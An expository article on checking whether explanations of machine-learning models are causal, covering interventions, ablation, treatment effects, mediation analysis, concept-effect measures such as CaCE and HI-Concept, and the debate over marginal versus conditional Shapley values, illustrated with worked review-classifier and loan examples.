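# Testing whether an explanation is causal by removing or changing the features it names

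## Explanations, interventions and treatment effects

A neural network turns an input into an output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, too many for a person to follow. Explanation methods simplify this by picking out a few features (words in a text, pixels in a picture, parts of the network itself) and presenting the output as depending on them. One way to check such an explanation is to remove or change a feature, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. That change is a treatment effect, the same kind of quantity that a medical trial estimates by comparing patients who took a drug with patients who did not.

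### What an explanation claims

Suppose a model reads a film review and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how favourable the review is. Someone explains a high score by pointing to the word "superb". Read as a causal claim, this explanation implies that the same review would score lower without "superb". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this reading from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation consists of claims about what would happen if something were changed.

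Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Some explanation methods give the same result even after a researcher replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones, so they don't describe the trained model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes part of faithfulness measurable by requiring that an explanation's importance scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes.

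Explanations name three kinds of features. Input elements are the pieces the model receives, such as words, pixels or the columns of a table. Concepts are properties of the input that people have a word for. For example, praise for the acting is a concept that a reviewer can express over several sentences without using the word "acting". Components are parts of the network whose output a researcher can overwrite. A component can be a neuron, a layer, an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in a text to another), or a direction in the space of activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. A circuit is a small set of components said to carry out one task.

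Many recent explanations name directions that come from a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network trained to rewrite each of the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Some entries have striking interpretations, such as one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. But the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the activations of a finished model, and this training doesn't test whether the model uses a given direction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that autoencoders started from different random seeds produce different dictionaries, which is another good reason to test an entry before believing its label.

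### Why correlation is not enough

A simple example is a classifier that scores a review 0.8 if the text contains "superb" and 0.2 otherwise. Half of all reviews contain the word. Enthusiastic reviewers also often use exclamation marks, which appear in 90% of the reviews with "superb" and 10% of the rest.

| The review contains | Share of reviews | Score as written | Score without exclamation marks | Score without "superb" |
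|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" and exclamation marks | 45% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "superb" only | 5% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| exclamation marks only | 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| neither | 45% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Observed reviews with exclamation marks have an average score of 0.74, because nine in ten of them contain "superb" (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74), while those without exclamation marks average 0.26. Deleting the marks changes no score, even though an explanation that named them would fit these observations and predict new scores fairly well.

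The two averages alone could not have shown this. A different classifier that uses only exclamation marks, returning 0.74 when they are present and 0.26 when they are absent, would produce the same averages, but deleting the marks would lower its score by 0.48. In this example, an analyst could still get the right answer from observational data by examining reviews that contain "superb" separately from those that don't, since the marks make no difference within either group. That works because there is only one rival feature and the analyst knows what it is. Real text has many correlated properties, and if "superb" and exclamation marks always appeared together, grouping the reviews could not separate their effects.

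A set of concepts from real models can also reproduce a model's predictions when no single concept matters much by itself. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, examined a small text classifier trained on film reviews. One method they tried was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Using the concepts it produced, they could reproduce the classifier's verdict on 85% of reviews, but switching off a single concept changed the output by only 0.001 on average. Concepts from their own method changed it by 0.150, but the 0.001 is more informative because they had trained their method to find concepts with large effects.

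### Setting a feature instead of observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that keeps observation and intervention apart. A structural causal model, as Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it, has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model accounts for;
- a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from other variables and the background;
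- a probability distribution over U.

For the film reviews, the background is each reviewer's opinion and habits. One function determines whether "superb" appears (W = 1 or 0), another determines whether exclamation marks appear (E = 1 or 0), and a third computes the score, S = 0.2 + 0.6W.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Under do(E = 0), no review has exclamation marks, whatever the reviewer's habits. The scores don't change, because the formula for S doesn't contain E. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) contrasts two distributions. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of the outcome in cases where X happened to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution we would see if somebody set X to x. In the example, the average score of reviews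 that happen to have exclamation marks is 0.74. If an editor added exclamation marks to every review, the average would be 0.5, the same as if the editor removed them all.

Pearl's definition also covers single cases. When the background is fixed at a value u, Yₓ(u) is the outcome the altered model gives for that case.

This description applies almost literally to a neural network. Each layer is a function of the layer before it, the first layer is a function of the input, and the researcher has every function. To carry out do(neuron = 0), the researcher overwrites the neuron's value with zero during a run and lets the later layers compute as usual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for setting inputs, activations, learned features and weights.

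Researchers also use Pearl's ranking of causal questions to ask how much an experiment can support. For a chatbot that refuses some requests, an association question is whether its activations predict refusal. An intervention question is whether overwriting those activations changes how often it refuses. A counterfactual question is whether different activations would have made it refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Evidence for an answer at one level does not by itself support an answer at the next. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This was a pilot study, and the result depends a good deal on how one reads verbs like "encodes", so the figure is best treated as a count of possible overstatements.

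### Individual and average effects

Statisticians have their own vocabulary for the same ideas, going back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. For a patient who may or may not take a drug for high blood pressure, the potential outcomes are Y(1), the patient's blood pressure with the drug, and Y(0), the blood pressure without it. The individual effect of the drug on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of that difference over many patients.

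Nobody can observe a drug's effect on an individual patient, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and one of the two outcomes is always missing. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) begins its account of causality with this "fundamental problem of causal inference". A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect, though not the effect on any individual patient.

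A trained model is much easier to test. The tester can score a review as written, delete a word and score it again, and nothing carries over from the first run to the second. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes this advantage to the fact that "the causal system is the predictor itself". The tester can see both potential outcomes for every input, and so observes individual effects rather than inferring them. In the example, deleting "superb" has an individual effect of −0.6 on each review that contains it and 0 on the others, for an average effect of −0.3 over all reviews. This method assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random violates the assumption in its text output, but the tester can compare the probabilities it assigns to possible next words before it picks one.

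Average effects are useful for describing a model's general behaviour, but they can hide differences between inputs. The word "unpredictable" might raise the score of a review about a thriller and lower that of a review about a car's steering. If the two effects are equally large and the two kinds of review equally common, the average effect is zero, even though the word changes every score.

The advantage also shrinks when the treatment is not a change to an input or an activation. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) studies the effect of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training begins. Observing the other potential outcome then requires training a second model. This can be impractical for a large network, which leaves only one outcome observed.

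Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about single cases in general, holding that counterfactual claims about one prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If the weights are fixed and the tester has specified completely what to overwrite, the second run computes Pearl's Yₓ(u), and in their own refusal example they accept that such a result supports a claim about that one run. Their caution still seems right on two points, because the result doesn't show whether the overwritten numbers were the concept that the explanation named, or whether the same thing would happen with other prompts.

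### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces a feature's value to remove the information it carried. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. They connect the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

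An ablation can be used in two basic ways. A necessity test removes the features that the explanation names and checks whether the output changes. A sufficiency test keeps those features, removes everything else and checks whether the output stays the same. The terms come from logic. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples that air is necessary for human life and that being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a neural network for protein sequences, ran a sufficiency test by setting every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the circuit alone reproduced the behaviour under study.

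A feature can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with hypothetical circuits built like logic gates, and the same applies to classifying reviews. Suppose a classifier gives a high score to any review containing "superb" or "masterpiece". In a review with both words, each is sufficient for the high score but neither is necessary, so deleting just one leaves the score high. If the classifier gives a high score only when both words are present, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

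Researchers don't always use "sufficiency" and "necessity" in the same way. Joshi and colleagues describe a set of components as sufficient when overwriting it is enough to shift the output, while Heimersheim and Nanda would count an overwrite that breaks a behaviour as evidence of necessity. It is safer to look at what an experiment removed and what it kept than to rely on either term.

A network has no value that means "absent", since each input position and each neuron always holds some number, and zero is a number like any other. Every ablation therefore replaces a feature's value with another, and the measured effect depends partly on the replacement.

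### The other meaning of "counterfactual"

Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part did not happen. In causal inference, the researcher chooses the "if" and wants to know the "then", such as what the score would have been without a particular word. Researchers use intervention tests to answer this kind of question, often with a counterfactual input, a version of the original in which only one feature is changed.

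A "counterfactual explanation" usually works in reverse, starting from a different decision and searching for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. David Martens and Foster Provost introduced the approach in 2014 to explain why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content. Their explanation listed the words whose removal would have changed the label. Similarly, a rejected job applicant might learn that mentioning Python and AI in the CV would have led to an interview.

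The search runs the model on an altered input, so it correctly shows that the change flips the decision, but it doesn't measure how much each feature contributes. Suppose the review classifier also adds 0.1 for the word "moving", and a website recommends any film whose review scores above 0.5. For a review that contains both words and scores 0.9, the search returns "delete 'superb'", which lowers the score to 0.3. The search doesn't return "moving", because deleting that word only lowers the score to 0.8, which is still above the threshold. An intervention test on "moving" would find an effect of −0.1.

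## Defining the effect of a feature

Before running a test, the tester has to decide which effect to measure, because even a single word can have several. For the classifier that looks for "superb", deleting the word lowers the score by 0.6 in each review that has it and by 0.3 on average over all reviews. Adding "superb" to every review would make the average score 0.6 higher than deleting it from every review. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different effects, and papers sometimes use the same name for more than one of them.

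### Impact

Zhao and colleagues define the impact of a concept c on an input x as the expected output with the concept set to zero, minus the expected output with the concept left as it was:

I(c, x) = E[y | x, c = 0] − E[y | x, c unchanged]

Here y is the model's output and E is the expected value. For a classifier that always returns the same output for the same input, the expected value is that output. Averaging I(c, x) over many inputs gives the impact of the concept, and averaging again over a set of concepts gives the impact of the set. Zhao and colleagues call the impact of one concept its "individual impact", but it would usually be called an average effect because it combines many inputs.

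The formula subtracts the original output from the output after removal, so a concept that raises the score, such as "superb", has a negative impact.

The average effect over a list of concepts can reveal little about any one of them. Ten concepts average 0.1 if each has an effect of 0.1, but also if one has an effect of 1 and the others have none. The average can also rise without any change in the concepts. After training, Zhao and colleagues discard concepts whose impact is close to zero, and the average over the remaining concepts is higher than the average over the full list.

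### Signed and absolute effects

The formula that Zhao and colleagues use for scoring differs from their definition. It takes the absolute value of the change on each input before adding the changes up, so a drop of 0.4 and a rise of 0.4 both count as 0.4. (As printed, the formula doesn't divide by the number of inputs, but the reported values only make sense as averages.)

The choice between the average effect and the mean absolute effect matters when a feature raises some scores and lowers others, as the word "unpredictable" might in reviews of thrillers and cars. If the word adds 0.4 to the score of every thriller review and subtracts 0.4 from the score of every car review, and the two kinds are equally common, its average effect is 0 but its mean absolute effect is 0.4. The mean absolute effect would also be 0.4 for a word that adds 0.4 to the score of every review, so that measure alone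 can't be used to distinguish the two words.

The signed average measures whether a feature raises or lowers the output overall, and by how much, while the absolute average measures how far the feature typically moves the output in either direction. Reporting both requires no extra runs.

Another drawback of averaging absolute values is that errors don't cancel. If the removal procedure itself randomly shifts the output up or down by 0.02, the signed average of these shifts approaches zero as the number of inputs grows, while the absolute average stays at 0.02. A small absolute effect therefore means little until the tester compares it with the effect of removing something irrelevant in the same way, such as a random direction in the same layer.

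When a classifier has several classes, the tester must also choose between measuring the change in one class's probability and measuring a distance between the full sets of probabilities before and after the intervention. Adding up the changes across classes doesn't work, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so the changes always add up to 0. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses half the sum of the absolute changes. With two classes, this equals the absolute change in either probability.

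### Which inputs to average over

A word that occurs in 1% of reviews and adds 0.6 to each of them has an average effect of only 0.006 over all reviews. Le Bail and colleagues point out that averaging over a whole dataset undervalues such rare features, and they report each measure twice, over all sentences and over only those that activate the feature. Statisticians call the second average the average treatment effect on the treated. It better measures how much a feature matters when it is present, while the average over all inputs measures how much the model's overall behaviour would change without the feature.

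A tester can also average within a subgroup, which gives a conditional average effect. This would show the two opposite effects of "unpredictable", but only if the tester thought to separate thrillers from cars.

Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, distinguish a feature's average effect from its effect in a single case. They define the effect of a yes-or-no feature with every other feature held at a fixed value, then average it over the combinations of other features that occur in the data. A feature counts as an "explanatory cause" of the model only if the absolute value of this average reaches a small threshold, so a feature whose effects cancel out exactly would fail. To explain a single prediction, they go back to all the features that directly influence the output, because a feature's effect in one case may differ from its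 average effect.

### Changing a concept where the input is produced

Deleting a word is easy, but a bicycle in a photograph is spread over thousands of pixels, and no single one of them is the bicycle. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, handled this by intervening one step earlier, in the process that generates the image. If f is the classifier, I the image and C a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

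CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The intervention sets the concept, the process then produces an image, and the classifier receives that image as usual. The effect is the difference between the classifier's average output if every image had the concept and its average output if none did. For the word "superb" in the reviews, this difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Deleting the word lowers the average output by only 0.3, because half of the reviews never had it.

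The result depends on the generating process as well as on the classifier. For example, pasting the same picture of a car onto every photograph may give a different effect from photographing streets that have cars in them. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails when concepts exclude each other.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the causal concept effect with a classifier that separates horizontal from vertical bars. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring the bars left the trained classifier's predictions unchanged, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an earlier method that looks for concepts as directions in a network's activations, gave colour a score of 1.0, its maximum. When they raised the correlation to 99%, the classifier relied on colour, and the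 effect was 0.58. TCAV again returned 1.0, so it couldn't distinguish a classifier that used colour from one that didn't.

Nobody can rerun the process that produced an ordinary photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. The estimate depends on how they used this model. For the bars with 99% correlation, generating both images from scratch gave 0.59, close to the true value of 0.58, while encoding a real image and regenerating it in the other colour gave 0.30.

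Two checks can test an estimate when the true effect is unknown. The estimated effect of the class label itself should be large, and that of a random dummy concept should be near zero. On a set of coloured digits, the estimates were 0.152 for the label and 0.003 for the dummy concept. The maximum possible value was 0.2, because the measure averages over ten classes and a complete switch from one digit to another changes only two of the ten probabilities. Failing either check is strong evidence against an estimate, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

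Later papers also use the name for other quantities. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the 2023 paper, calls its absolute-value score "CACE" and credits it to Goyal and colleagues, although it removes a direction inside the network and ignores the sign. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of edited restaurant reviews, defines an "absolute causal concept effect" that takes the absolute value after averaging over inputs. A concept that raises the model's output by 0.4 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.4 on the rest would score 0 under the CEBaB definition and 0.4 under the 2024 one, so the figures are not comparable.

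### Total, direct and indirect effects

A change to the input can reach the output by many routes, and an explanation that names a component claims that some of the effect passes through it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured this with a method that medical researchers use for drugs with side effects. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then acts by two paths:

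- drug → disease
- drug → headache → aspirin → disease

A neuron can take the place of the aspirin:

- word in the prompt → rest of the network → output
- word in the prompt → neuron → output

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They express each effect as a proportional change in this ratio, and distinguish three:

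- The total effect comes from changing "nurse" to "man" and letting the whole network respond. Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. It shows how much the word matters by all routes together.
- The natural direct effect comes from changing "nurse" to "man" while holding the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". It shows how much would still change if the neuron didn't respond.
- The natural indirect effect comes from leaving "nurse" in place and setting the neuron to the value it has for "man". It shows how much would change if only the neuron responded.

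These effects are "natural" because the neuron always takes a value that one of the two prompts produces. A controlled direct effect, which Shmueli and colleagues also list, fixes the intermediate variable at one chosen value in every case.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, explains why the indirect effect needed a new definition. Holding the aspirin constant blocks the path through it and leaves the direct effect, but in a nonlinear system no variable can be held constant to isolate the indirect effect. His solution requires giving someone no drug but exactly the aspirin they would have taken with the drug. This is hard to do with patients, but in a neural network the tester only has to copy a number from one run into another.

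The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in a network. The following examples measure effects as plain differences and change the input so that both the direct and indirect routes switch from off to on.

| The output | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 0.5 for each route that is on | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| is 1 only if both routes are on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
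| is 1 if either route is on | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the neuron is necessary, but its indirect effect is zero. Its importance shows up if the tester starts from the changed input and sets only the neuron back to its old value, which lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the last row, the same reversal doesn't change the output. A report of an indirect effect should therefore state which run was the starting point.

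Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect for attention heads in GPT-2, and that changing 10 of the 144 heads in the small version matched the effect of changing all of them. Changing neurons separately in the same version gave indirect effects that summed to 4.0, but changing all of them together gave an indirect effect of 112.3, a gap Vig and colleagues call synergy. Some of the gap could come from measuring ratios, because two neurons that each multiply the ratio by 10 have separate effects of 9 and a joint effect of 99. However, they report that their results were robust to other measures, including ones based on differences in probability.

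Zhao and colleagues' definition of impact covers only the last part of such a path. Setting a concept inside the network to zero shows how much the later layers depend on it, but not which words in the review produced it.

### The 2023 experiment

Zhao and colleagues devised their definition to improve on methods that selected concepts for reproducing a model's predictions. Their method, HI-Concept, looks for ten directions, each representing a concept, in the activations just before a classifier's final layer. A small network reconstructs the activations from the strengths of these concepts, and the final layer computes its output from the reconstruction. To remove a concept, they set its strength to zero and reconstruct the activations again. Training rewards faithful reconstruction, distinct concepts, and a large absolute change in the output when a concept is removed.

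They tested the method on IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and on AG-News articles, labelled with one of four topics. For each dataset they explained three classifiers: a six-layer transformer trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of Google's language models BERT and T5. The table gives their results for BERT on IMDB. Recovering accuracy is the share of inputs for which the rebuilt activations lead to the same prediction as the original ones, and accuracy change is the average change in that share when they remove one concept.

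| Method | Impact | Accuracy change | Recovering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 0.104 | 9.47% | 94.53% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.057 | 4.10% | 93.86% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.050 | 0.06% | 95.84% |
| K-means | 0.038 | 1.56% | 98.69% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.002 | 0.02% | 96.68% |

Zhao and colleagues' main baseline is ConceptSHAP, which selects concepts for reproducing predictions. HI-Concept has twice its impact. The gap between HI-Concept and β-TCVAE, a method for separating the factors behind a dataset, is a little smaller in impact and much smaller in accuracy change. HI-Concept had the highest impact in five of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. The exception was the small transformer on AG-News, where β-TCVAE scored 0.049 and HI-Concept 0.045.

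An obvious objection is that only HI-Concept was trained to maximise impact, the measure used to compare the methods. When Zhao and colleagues trained it without the reward for impact, its impact for BERT fell from 0.058 to 0.029, close to ConceptSHAP's 0.025. Nearly all of its advantage over ConceptSHAP in that case therefore came from the reward. (The caption of the results table names IMDB, but the text and the figures match AG-News.)

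The result still shows that the method found directions with large effects in its rebuilt version of the classifier, because Zhao and colleagues measured impact on inputs they had not used for training. But large effects alone don't make a good explanation. The label itself has about as large an effect as any concept can have, which is why Goyal and colleagues could use it as a check, yet "the model chose sports because of its sports concept" explains very little. Zhao and colleagues observed that each concept mostly corresponded to one class in the layer they used for their main results. Concepts from earlier layers of BERT mixed the classes more and had even higher impact, so this correspondence can't account for every high score.

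A more serious problem is that both runs in the comparison, with and without the concept, pass through the reconstruction network. Suppose a classifier's activations contain one number for "superb" and one for exclamation marks, and its output depends only on the first. A concept method keeps only the exclamation marks, and its reconstruction network learns to fill in "superb" from them. If the two features agree in 90% of reviews, as in the earlier example, the classifier makes the right prediction 90% of the time when it runs on the reconstructed activations. Removing the exclamation-mark concept then lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2 in half of the reviews, a mean absolute effect of 0.3, even though exclamation marks have no effect in the original classifier.

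Zhao and colleagues' main safeguard, recovering accuracy, addresses only part of this objection. A value of 94.53% shows that the rebuilt classifier usually predicts the same label as BERT before any feature is removed, but the two could still respond differently to a removal, and impact is supposed to measure that response. Recovering accuracy also compares only predicted labels, so a probability of 0.95 that becomes 0.55 counts as recovered.

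Their training procedure gives some further protection. Halfway through training, when they add the reward for impact, they freeze the reconstruction network and adjust only the concept directions. This keeps the network from learning to exaggerate effects, although the directions can still shift towards whatever the network responds to most. A direct check would be to subtract each concept's direction from BERT's original activations and see whether the output changes by a similar amount.

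Impact is meaningless when reconstruction fails completely. For T5 on AG-News, ConceptSHAP recovered 0.00% of the predictions and had an impact of 0.000, so we cannot learn from this result how T5 uses those concepts. The same problem affects a prominent result in the 2024 version, which explains Llama-7B, a larger language model from Meta, on AG-News. It reports an accuracy change of 27.79%, against 2.83% for ConceptSHAP. But ConceptSHAP's reconstruction matched only 17% of Llama's predictions before any concept was removed, so removing one could not reduce accuracy by much. The 2024 version also revises the main figures for BERT on IMDB slightly downwards, to an impact of 0.099, an accuracy change of 8.99% and a recovering accuracy of 92.97%.

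The human study in the 2023 paper measured how strongly HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP highlight the words that people consider causal. Four annotators read 100 AG-News articles with BERT's predictions and picked up to three words in each that they considered most causal. These words had an average "impact score" of 0.83 under HI-Concept and 0.41 under ConceptSHAP. The score is calculated without removing anything, by multiplying the strength of the leading concepts in an article by the weight that a visualisation method gives to each word. The study therefore shows that HI-Concept highlights words that people find plausible, which is not evidence that BERT's output depends on them. The comparison between the two methods is also uncertain. The threshold for treating a concept as absent was 0.1 for HI-Concept and 0.3 for ConceptSHAP, which may have lowered ConceptSHAP's scores for all words. Scores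 for the words that nobody picked would have helped to show whether it did.

Le Bail and colleagues later compared their own method, based on sparse autoencoders, with HI-Concept as a baseline on seven language models and four datasets. They describe HI-Concept as the state of the art and their own method as second-best on causal measures, but say their method's concepts were sparser and more likely to have a single meaning. They concluded that there is a trade-off between causal effect and interpretability.

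## Changing the model's input or changing the world it describes

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The form asks for income and savings, but the model's formula uses only savings. It starts at 0.5 and adds 0.01 for every $1,000 saved, so an applicant with $10,000 gets 0.6. If a tester changes the income field from $30,000 to $40,000, the prediction stays at 0.6. But if the applicant's employer raised her pay by $10,000, she might save another $5,000 within a year, which would raise the prediction to 0.65.

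An explanation that names income therefore fails when the test edits the income on the form, but passes when the applicant gets a raise. In mediation terms, editing the form measures the direct effect of income on the prediction, while the raise measures the total effect, which here occurs entirely through savings.

Changing a model's input can change its prediction without changing the outcome it predicts. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. A model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales will predict more of them when someone enters a higher sales figure, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause more drownings.

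| What changes | What the tester measures | Income, in the bank's model | Ice-cream sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number in the input field | Prediction | No effect | Effect |
| The thing itself | Prediction | Effect | Effect |
| The thing itself | Outcome | Probably an effect | No effect |

Much of the argument about feature importance is about which of these rows an explanation should report.

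### Shapley values and the features left out

The argument has mostly been about Shapley values, which the SHAP method uses. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one input and its average prediction. Start with no feature values known, reveal them one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

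φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the values in S are known. The credits always add up to the payoff.

The formula doesn't specify how to compute v(S). A model can't run with empty fields, so the unknown ones have to be filled. Conditional sampling fills them with values from inputs that share the known values, so an applicant with a known income of $200,000 gets the savings of someone who also earns $200,000. Marginal sampling ignores the known values and draws from all inputs, so the same applicant might get anyone's savings.

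Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small example. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. In the data the two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the expected predictions are:

| Known features | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
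|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional sampling, revealing either feature first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, and revealing the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, even though the model never uses x2. Under marginal sampling, revealing x2 doesn't change the expected prediction in either order, so x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 0.5.

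### The case for marginal sampling

Janzing and colleagues don't treat this as a matter of taste. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers that someone plugs into the algorithm. The true features may cause one another in complicated ways, but the numbers in the input fields don't: overwriting one leaves the others as they were. For a set T of overwritten inputs, it follows that

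E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where Y is the model's output and the remaining inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution. This is marginal sampling. The only causal knowledge it needs is that the inputs cause the output, which is certain for any program.

When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is itself the right quantity, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve it.

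They also report that marginal sampling came closer to the correct credits in experiments on linear models. This adds little to the argument, because they defined the correct credit as a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal sampling computes for a linear model.

In the example, the tester has to run the model on (1, 0), an input that never occurs, to find the marginal value for x1 alone. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that marginal Shapley values can be undefined when the average includes structurally impossible combinations.

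The impossible input also matters because the data don't determine what a model should output there. The functions x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 give the same predictions on every input that occurs. At (1, 1), marginal sampling assigns x1 and x2 credits of 0.5 and 0 for the first function, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. Conditional sampling assigns 0.25 each for all three. So marginal sampling can give different credits to models that behave identically in use, while conditional sampling can't show whether a model uses x1 or x2. Which of these is the defect depends on what the tester wants to know.

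### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) base their answer on this point. They call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", names that are now common. "Interventional" here means intervening on the input fields only. They argue that neither version is right in general and give one application for each.

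Chen and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether borrowers on the LendingClub website will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them, in that order, to their averages over all applicants. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. But the model was a logistic regression, for which a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount by which setting that feature to its average lowers the log odds, so the marginal ranking was bound to produce the larger drop. The test also changed only the model's inputs, not the applicants' circumstances, so it shows which features the model responds to but not what an applicant should do.

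The second application is the search for genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

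This is a fair argument for conditional sampling when the model is only a means of studying the data. It doesn't show that conditional credit identifies causes, since a gene with no effect also gets credit if it correlates with one that has an effect. An Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with marginal sampling but took only seconds to fit. The main computation for the conditional values took six hours.

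Conditional sampling can even give credit to a feature that isn't an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional sampling because it correlates with the inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a disagreement over whether explanations should show this "indirect influence". Some researchers think they should, because a lender's model can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Chen and colleagues say this kind of credit can help detect bias, but add that a simple correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in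 for a missing feature.

The disagreement continues in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which contrasts the view of Janzing and colleagues with that of Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland, who prefer conditional sampling for risk management because marginal sampling can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) develops confidence intervals for a conditional measure but says that the choice is "not a settled matter" and that the two versions estimate different quantities. Both points seem right. Users of tree-based models often get the marginal version without choosing it, because recent releases of the TreeSHAP software use it by default.

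### Following the causal graph

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object to both kinds of sampling. Marginal sampling captures only direct effects, so it gives no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts through other features. Conditional sampling does give such credit, but it gives the same credit to features that are merely correlated. They propose setting the known features by intervention in the world and letting the other features respond according to a causal graph.

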